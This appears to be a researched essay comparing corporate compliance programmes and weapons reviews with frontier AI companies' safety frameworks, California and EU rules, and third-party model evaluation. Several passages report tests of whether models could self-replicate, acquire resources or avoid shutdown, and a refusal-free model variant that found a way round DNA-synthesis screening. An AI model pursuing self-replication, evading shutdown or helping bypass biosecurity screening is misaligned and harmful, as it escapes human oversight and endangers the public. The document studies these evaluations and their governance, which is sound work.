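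Caremark already had legal review. Its employees used a guide to contracts that lawyers usually checked every year, and lawyers inside and outside the company advised the directors that its contracts were lawful. In February 1993 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse reported to the directors' ethics committee that it had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. The following year a grand jury charged Caremark with paying a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that it marketed. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to governments, private insurers and others.

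Shareholders sued the directors over these losses. Allen had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, which depended on how strong the claims were. He read *Graham* narrowly and concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings legal problems to their attention. He based this partly on the Sentencing Guidelines, writing that any rational person trying to run a company responsibly would take account of the higher penalties and the chance to reduce them. Rules for sentencing convicted companies thus became a reference point for the boards of companies not accused of any crime.

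But Allen made it very hard to hold a director liable. Shareholders would have to show a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. He also held that judges should consider how directors reached a decision, not whether it was a good one. On that basis he found the claims extremely weak and approved the settlement. Although earlier legal review had failed, the settlement mostly required more of it. Managers had to review existing contracts with help from outside lawyers and get advance approval for new contract forms.

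Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in 2006. McGreal, writing in 2018, considered it largely symbolic because courts still deferred heavily to directors. In 2019 the court allowed a suit to go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that has set up a committee and kept minutes is much safer, even if the committee misses something important.

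### Legal endogeneity

Courts have also treated employers' own procedures as a sign of compliance with the law. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call the underlying process legal endogeneity, because the meaning of a law develops partly inside the organisations that must follow it.

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not list the steps an employer should take to avoid it. Employers responded with visible measures such as grievance procedures, formal performance evaluations and policies against harassment. As more employers adopted these measures, they came to look like the normal way for a reasonable organisation to comply. Lawyers and judges then began to infer that an employer who had them did not discriminate.

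Edelman and colleagues tested this theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judicial deference to such procedures increased over the period. Deference was most likely when the plaintiff had little power, and when the legal theory required the judge to decide something about the organisation that cannot be observed directly, such as an employer's motive. Written procedures, such as those in a staff handbook, give the judge something to examine directly.

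Procedures can be good evidence if the judge examines how they work. Suppose two employers have the same harassment policy and the same kind of complaint line. One investigates all 40 complaints it receives in a year and dismisses several managers, while the other investigates none of its complaints. A judge who looks only at the policy would treat the two employers alike.

Such deference probably affects who wins. Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of these procedures. Part of the difference could arise because employers with a strong defence also have better procedures. The sample also includes only written opinions, so it misses the many disputes that settle without one.

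Courts sometimes turned this habit into a rule. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. To use it, an employer must show, among other things, that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Employers usually offer a written policy with a complaints procedure as evidence of that care.

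This goes further than the treatment of custom in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the tugs' owner lost even though he had followed the usual practice of the trade. A similar process could develop under the new AI laws that hold developers to their own policies, but those laws require developers to write a policy, while employers had to come up with the procedures themselves under the Civil Rights Act.

### Cosmetic compliance

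If judges reward companies for having a procedure, a company can save money by having one that does little. Krawiec makes this criticism of American law in general in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. An organisation can reduce or avoid liability under environmental, tort, employment, corporate, securities and health-care law by showing that it has "effective" internal compliance structures. Krawiec finds little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they do not, and suggests that they may largely serve a "window-dressing function". Laufer (2017), in *A Very Special Milestone*, is similarly critical of the government's part in this arrangement, and links the growth in compliance spending to periodic threats from regulators and to "evidence-empty diligence principles".

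The Sentencing Commission's staff are much more positive. Grilli and colleagues call the guidelines' criteria the gold standard for compliance programmes. They also report that 89.6 per cent of sentenced organisations had no programme, and suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecutions.

That percentage means little unless we know how many law-abiding organisations have programmes. About 70 per cent of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often manage without formal programmes. If 90 per cent of similar law-abiding firms also lacked one, the figure would be what we would expect if programmes had no effect. Roughly 500 of the sentenced organisations had some kind of programme, and courts gave credit to only 11. The data leave out any crimes that programmes prevented, so this low number doesn't show that programmes are ineffective.

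Caremark's history offers more direct evidence that internal rules can change conduct. In October 1991 the company's predecessor stopped paying doctors management fees for services to Medicare and Medicaid patients. From September 1992 a regional head had to approve every contract with a doctor, and from 1993 local managers needed head-office approval for payments under contracts with health-care providers. By 1995 Caremark had announced an end to all its remaining financial relationships with doctors in three lines of business. These rules stopped payments that the company had been making for years.

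They were also late. Federal investigators had begun work in August 1991, and the payments described in the Minneapolis indictment continued until 1993. The kind of rule a company adopts probably matters too. Caremark's original guide told employees not to pay doctors in exchange for referrals, which left room to argue about what a payment was for. A ban on management fees is easier to enforce, because an auditor only has to check whether anyone paid one.

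One company that changed its rules while under investigation cannot show what programmes do elsewhere, so this evidence does not refute Krawiec's charge. It does suggest that a programme works better when it restricts specific transactions and someone outside the company is likely to look at them. The guidelines' seven criteria require neither specific restrictions nor outside scrutiny. They mostly concern how a programme is organised, and a company could meet many of them on paper with rules as vague as Caremark's first guide.

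### Weapons under Article 36

Military lawyers carry out legal review in the strict sense, because they are supposed to examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

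Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as a 1995 protocol does with lasers designed to blind people permanently. They also consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The answers depend heavily on technical evidence, such as how accurate the weapon is and what wounds it causes.

Article 36 does not specify how to gather this evidence, who should do the review or whether the reviewer can stop a purchase. Two states that want to buy the same artillery shell could therefore review it very differently and both claim to have met their obligation. One might have engineers measure how far the fragments travel, ask doctors about the likely injuries, and let its lawyers block the contract. The other might have one official read the manufacturer's brochure and sign a form.

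The protocol did not create a body to examine reviews, and states do not have to publish them, so an outside evaluator would not notice if a state skipped one. The International Committee of the Red Cross issued a guide to weapons review in 2006, but states are free to ignore it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, and only a small minority are publicly known to have a standing procedure for reviewing weapons. Others may review weapons case by case or in secret, so the number of states that do no review is unknown.

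The United States reviews new weapons even though it has never ratified the protocol that makes review a treaty duty. The Defense Department has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. The department develops many weapons and employs many lawyers. A small country that buys a few weapons from abroad may have neither the test data nor anyone trained to assess it, and may assume that the seller has already done the legal review.

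### Why companies went further than states

Compliance programmes are far more common among large American companies than standing weapons reviews are among states, even though Article 36 requires states to review new weapons and the Sentencing Guidelines only offer companies an incentive. The strength of the obligation therefore cannot explain the difference.

A single programme could help a company in several ways. A prosecutor might decline to bring charges, a judge might reduce a fine, and directors could point to the programme if shareholders sued. None of these benefits was certain, and judges almost never reduced a fine because of a programme. A state that skips a weapons review faces no comparable consequences, because no court routinely asks to see the review and other governments would usually have trouble finding out that it was missing.

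The Commission also gave companies a short public list of what to do. A lawyer could turn the seven criteria into a programme for one client and reuse much of it for the next, as accountants reuse their methods in SOC 2 audits. The list required someone to run the programme and someone senior to answer for it, which created jobs for people with an interest in keeping programmes going. DiMaggio and Powell would expect such people to spread common practices as they changed employers. Military lawyers can learn from the Red Cross guide and from one another, but they often cannot show their reviews to colleagues abroad because the reviews may contain secrets about how a weapon performs.

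Compliance programmes are hard to assess for many of the same reasons they were easy to adopt. A company can copy the list without showing that its programme prevents crime, and usually no judge will ever check. Publishing weapons reviews would let outsiders compare them and might encourage more states to carry them out. But if outsiders checked only whether a review existed, a state could satisfy them with the brochure and the signed form.

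## How did AI companies' own safety policies become a reference for law?

From 2023, several frontier AI companies published policies on dangerous capabilities, although no law required it. The policies grew out of a small, informal test of whether a chatbot could copy itself. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York later wrote such policies into their rules. The order was different for corporate compliance programmes, which American companies built around criteria that a public commission had already published.

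### The pilot tests of 2023

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. TIME reported in March 2024 that she wanted a neutral third party to develop AI evaluations and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside the company. She founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. ARC Evals became independent in December 2023 under the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

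Barnes's team first examined whether a model could earn money, use it to buy computing power and run more copies of itself. She explained that this took less specialised knowledge than testing whether a model could help with biological weapons. She also worried that nobody could simply turn off a system that acted fully independently.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals several early versions to test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But the testers could not fine-tune it (train it further) for these tasks, and they did not have access to the version that was released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in such areas had limited the earlier versions.

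In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR describes its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

ARC Evals' question of whether a model could replicate itself spread before there was a reliable way to answer it. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 leading companies, which included testing whether new models could "self-replicate". OpenAI later ran such tests on its own model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one task in which the model had access to a cloud computing account and had to load and run another language model. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. It also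 failed all ten trials of some machine learning tasks from METR.

### The first responsible scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. In the announcement, the company credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired the policy and said it hoped the policy would be useful to policymakers and other companies.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account Anthropic wrote for the British government, gives a chess program as an example of level 1. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, where a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act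 on its own. Anthropic left level 4 undefined because it thought current systems were too far from it.

Each level required stricter safety and security measures than the one below. Anthropic committed to pause the development of more powerful models or delay their release if its models became more capable than its measures could handle.

A week later ARC Evals set out what any such policy should contain. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts:

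1. Limits: the signs of dangerous capability that would make further scaling unsafe.
2. Protections: the measures needed to contain the danger.
3. Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs.
4. Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and protections cannot improve quickly.
5. Accountability: ways for outsiders to check whether the developer keeps its commitments, and to criticise them.

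Suppose tests show that a model could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen. The developer would have to keep users from getting this help and keep anyone from stealing the model. If it could not ensure that users were blocked from getting the help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would stop developing further models with that capability until its security improved.

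METR saw these policies as practice that would teach developers which tests and protections worked. Regulators could later draw on that experience and hire the people who had it. METR did not design the policies for lawmakers or want them to replace regulation, and it expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

It also allowed a developer to keep scaling despite the pause if its competitors' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

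### From one policy to twelve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's Prepared Remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he says it arose from the difficulty of measuring risk in a field where available computing power was growing eightfold each year. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

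OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted the basic design, in which a developer defines a dangerous level of capability, tests for it and says what it will do if a model reaches that level. OpenAI called its thresholds High and Critical, and Google DeepMind called its thresholds critical capability levels.

At a summit in Seoul that same month, companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the agreement nor published a framework.

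The Seoul summit did more to get developers to publish frameworks than to get them to include METR's five parts. Most of the twelve developers use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause. Outside checks also became weaker. OpenAI promised in the trial version of its framework to keep enabling external research and government access, but only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained in version 2, from April 2025.

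The tests were still immature. Two months before the Seoul summit, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME, "The evals are not ready." An official at the US AI Safety Institute said that nobody yet had a systematic method. By then President Biden had already ordered companies to report safety test results to the government, but his successor later revoked the order.

### What the laws require

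The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. A developer whose models pose systemic risks can sign the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that they must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months and send the office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

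California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. After any "material modification", a term the act does not define, they have thirty days to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

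New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

These rules adopted the companies' practice of publishing a framework with thresholds and tests. California did not make the pause a general duty. It also lets each developer set its own thresholds, while the European code at least sets criteria for the framework as a whole.

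Legal endogeneity developed gradually in employment law, through court rulings. California's legislature did something similar in one step by making a company's own document the basis for a fine.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "as appropriate", and both then go seven months without a test. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the vaguer promise carries less risk of a fine.

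### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework scored between 0 per cent (no mention) and 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

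| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
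| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score was 18 per cent. A developer that copied the best of the twelve developers' provisions for each criterion would score 54 per cent.

The developers did fairly well on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. They did worst on criteria that would let an outsider predict or challenge the decision. None scored above 10 per cent for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed, and none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. No developer promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

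These scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI researchers had helped write the paper that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose the G42 work and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. They also assessed only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and one that ignored its own detailed document would still score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

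The low marks partly reflect a demanding benchmark for a young industry. The gap between 18 and 54 per cent is harder to excuse, because at least one developer had already written each of the better provisions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently suit companies' internal learning better than outside accountability, which is what California's law depends on them for.

### Changes that companies did not announce

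A framework can also change after a regulator or customer has read it. In September 2026 Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a study of how openly developers revise their frameworks. He collected 43 versions and re-uploads from the twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what the company would test, how firmly it promised to test it or what would follow from a result. He then checked whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

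For eight pairs, the company had published such an account. These contained 392 material changes:

- The company clearly announced 140.
- It mentioned the general subject of another 134, but not what had changed or in which direction.
- It did not mention 118 at all.

On a strict count, then, 64 per cent of the changes were silent, and on a lenient count 30 per cent.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy included a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Version 3.0 dropped the figure, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta replaced its policy in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

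Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened, removed or relocated one. Companies also added 173 new commitments. With these included, slightly fewer than half of all material changes loosened or removed a commitment.

Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening their policies than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were about the same, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies usually gave some hint of a weakening, but they were vaguer about it than about a strengthening.

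The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Agreement was poor on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though two other Claude models produced similar overall rates on a sample of fifty commitments.

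There is no sign yet that legal duties have made revisions more open or that the threat of fines has sped up the weakening. The strict silent rate was 60 per cent for the three pairs completed before California's law took effect and 67 per cent for the five completed afterwards. The weakening share fell slightly, from 78 to 72 per cent. We can't conclude much from either comparison because there were so few revisions and companies could prepare for the law in advance.

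### Anthropic rewrites the original

Anthropic replaced its framework two months after the SaferAI assessment ranked the company first. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on competitors.

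Anthropic had already narrowed its promise to pause. In 2024 it replaced the original general promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not meet the level 3 safeguards at once, and did not mention the change in its changelog. Under version 2.2 it would still pause training if a new model needed security that Anthropic did not yet have. In the passage Zhu identifies as the successor to this promise, Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only until it no longer has a significant lead.

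*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that some earlier commitments became recommendations, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" but does not promise to follow on its own.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He describes the earlier text fairly, and METR's outline had also allowed for reckless competitors. But METR treated that case as an emergency, whereas Anthropic made competition part of the ordinary conditions for a pause in version 3.0.

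Anthropic explained the end of the unconditional pause at length, but some of the other changes were harder to find. Zhu counts 86 material changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic did not mention 27 of the 86, including the removal of its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

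Anthropic's revision directly changed only its own commitments, whereas a revision to UL's e-bike standard can apply to every manufacturer. Its effect on other developers is less certain and depends on clauses about competitors. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors have already created. If one developer lowers its safeguards, the others can therefore lower theirs without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues warn of this possibility but give no example.

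The effect on Anthropic's legal position is easier to trace. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose rules on revision follow the wording of California's law almost exactly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and on 24 July the company changed a compliance framework threshold for models that automate AI research to align with the new policy. Zhu could not check the change against the earlier text because Anthropic had withdrawn the three previous versions from the site that hosted them.

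American federal regulations that refer to a private standard apply only the approved edition, but under California's law a new edition of a developer's safety policy applies as soon as the developer adopts it. California's approach avoids binding companies to outdated tests, which is a real advantage in a field that changes so quickly, but it also lets a company change a rule it might otherwise break.

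### Did lawmakers codify good practice?

On a favourable reading, lawmakers took the best practice available and made it law unusually fast. The European code came only 22 months after Anthropic's first policy, while American engineers published their boiler code almost half a century after the Hartford company began insuring boilers. The comparison is generous to AI, though, because those engineers could study decades of explosions and inspections, whereas the companies that wrote the AI frameworks were mostly preparing for harms that had not yet occurred. Waiting for similar experience would have left governments with no rules for years, and METR had recommended practising first for much the same reason.

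Critics can object that the companies wrote the test they would later have to pass. This objection fits California's law better than it fits the history, since Anthropic credited a nonprofit with the underlying framework. Under the law, a developer can change its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and gives a reason. Companies also helped shape the US Sentencing Commission's criteria, but none of them could change those criteria afterwards. California is stricter in one respect, because it can fine a developer for breaking its framework even if no one has been harmed, whereas judges apply the Commission's criteria only after a conviction.

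The evidence that the rules codified the best available practice is stronger for Europe than for California. Codifying it would have meant requiring something close to the strongest provisions developers had already written. The European code moves in that direction by setting criteria that a framework must meet, some of them similar to SaferAI's. California mainly requires developers to be open about their policies and follow them.

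Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their safety policies and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort, and it would have exposed the missing figure in Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic abandoned its unconditional commitment to pause openly, so a list would not have prevented that. To prevent it, a legislature would have to write the pause into law and decide which test result triggers it.

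## Who sets the terms for outside testing of frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer's safety framework states what the company will test for, but customers and regulators may want someone else to do the testing. An outside evaluator needs access to the model, preferably before release, and only the developer can provide it. The two sides have to agree on how long the evaluator gets, which version of the model it tests, who chooses the methods and who decides what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically settle these points in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

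By late 2026, evaluators, researchers, the developers' association and a network of governments had each published a document that could make outside testing more uniform.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its notice for the forum's launch event. The standard, AEF-1, came out in 2025 and sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluators. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, chairs the forum and is the standard's first-named author.

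SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions. Between them, these accounts cover five subjects:

- Access and resources: the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. It has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
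- Conflicts of interest: the developer does not control the evaluator, and the evaluator discloses its funding and other relevant ties.
- Autonomy: the evaluator decides on the scope and methods, and on how to present the results.
- Transparency: the report explains what the evaluator did and what access it had.
- Sensitive information: the evaluator may withhold dangerous details and trade secrets. At SecureBio, a developer can point out confidential business information before publication but cannot remove unfavourable findings.

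The right to publish is a real advance on 2023, when METR had no right to share what it found in GPT-4.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows why the type of access matters. OpenAI gave SecureBio both a release candidate and a variant without the model's trained refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The release candidate refused, while the variant identified a known but inconvenient method that evaded one commercial screening algorithm in most attempts. With only the release candidate, SecureBio would have learned that the model refused the task, but not what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusal.

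AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure. An evaluator answers a list of questions about its working conditions and conflicts of interest, and readers decide how much any shortcoming matters. In this respect it resembles a SOC 2 report that lists exceptions.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical blog post that quotes the standard clause by clause, argues that the questions leave gaps. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

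Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". He cites METR's own report for this, so METR appears to have disclosed the talks even though the question did not cover them.

AEF-1 also requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A competitor of the developer could still control the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake the competitor held. Such examples show which conflicts the checklist can miss, but they do not establish that a conflict changed any result. Brundage and colleagues, including Stosz, recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, which would largely close the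 checklist's gap on employment.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1. OpenAI had agreed to five business days for the evaluation, whereas AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. It ended up with four business days, or six calendar days.

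SecureBio therefore had four of the 20 days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. OpenAI did not provide the fifth day it had agreed to, but even with that day, SecureBio would have been 15 days short.

Earlier in the year, SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, a period of eight calendar days, six of them weekdays. Outside testers had less time with the later model, though two tests do not establish a trend. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects the problem to get worse.

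Lost time limits manual probing more than automated testing. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol included four sets of knowledge questions, three evaluations in which the model carried out longer tasks, and manual probing by biologists. With enough computing power, an evaluator can run many automated tests at once. Manual probing is harder to speed up because the experts choose their next questions after seeing the last answers. If each round took two business days, 20 days would allow ten rounds, but four days would allow only two, with no time to investigate a surprising answer from the second round.

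Evaluators wrote the 20-day figure and benefit from longer access, so it is not neutral. AEF-1 says only that this much time is "often" necessary, so an evaluator can apparently publish a four-day test alongside its AEF-1 disclosures if it is open about the shortfall.

### Why evaluators accept such terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down four days of testing may get none, while the developer can usually release the model anyway. UL was in a much stronger position because manufacturers needed its label, whereas OpenAI did not need SecureBio's approval to sell Astra.

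The evaluator will also want access to the developer's next model. METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and says it controls its own research methods. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others without payment. Declining fees removes one source of pressure, but it does not help an evaluator whose main worry is not being invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot solve this problem.

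Evaluators could have more influence if they all refused to work below a shared minimum. A developer that wanted to cite an outside test would then have to give an evaluator 20 days. But if only one evaluator refuses, the developer can ask a less demanding one, and the public learns nothing from the test that never happens. SecureBio ran its test and published the dates, which gave readers some evidence about the model and let them see how little time SecureBio had. It also showed OpenAI that a reputable evaluator would accept four days.

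### The four AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1 mainly concerns the conditions of a particular evaluation. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose auditing a whole company's safety and security practices. The lead author, Miles Brundage, directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). His co-authors come from universities, policy institutes and evaluators including METR and Transluce, and one works at UL Solutions. Some of them would benefit from greater demand for audits. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

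The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Confidence it allows | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Limited conclusions, which depend on the company's honesty | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
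| AAL-2 | More non-public information and more of the company's overall risks | Greater, because less rests on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, internal processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough for the auditor to check for deception by the company | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

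If an evaluator finds that a company's chatbot refuses to help design a pathogen, an AAL-1 audit could report that result for the version the company supplied. But the company's own staff might use a version that does not refuse, and poor security might let a thief copy that version. At AAL-2, auditors would examine internal records and interview staff to assess such risks more closely, though they would still have to trust some of what the company told them.

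Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Auditors should therefore list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, if an auditor tested a model with a particular filter switched on, the finding would expire when the developer replaced the filter.

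The levels give buyers and lawmakers a short scale, as Roger Schell wanted the Orange Book to do. The top grades, AAL-3 and AAL-4, describe work that nobody can yet do, as did class A2, which was dropped from the Orange Book. Brundage and colleagues keep AAL-3 and AAL-4 as research targets, which is reasonable as long as no buyer puts them in a contract.

### What companies and governments have written

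The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes its members' approach in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams first assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether the company's protections are adequate. Outsiders may contribute at either stage by confirming the company's results, testing the same question by independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

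The report recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". This qualification matters more than the three functions because it lets the developer decide when an outsider is needed. A developer could ask virologists to test one model, release the next with only internal tests, and still follow the report. SecureBio's four days with Astra would also be consistent with the report, though that is much less time than AEF-1 describes.

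Governments have concentrated on measurement. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on automated evaluations of language models. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes the guidance will make evaluations easier to compare and says it is meant to support third-party evaluators.

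Two laboratories can give the same questions to the same model and report different scores. One might let the model search the internet and try each question five times, while the other allows a single attempt without tools. Shared methods would reduce such differences, or at least make them visible, but they would not have given SecureBio more time for its evaluation.

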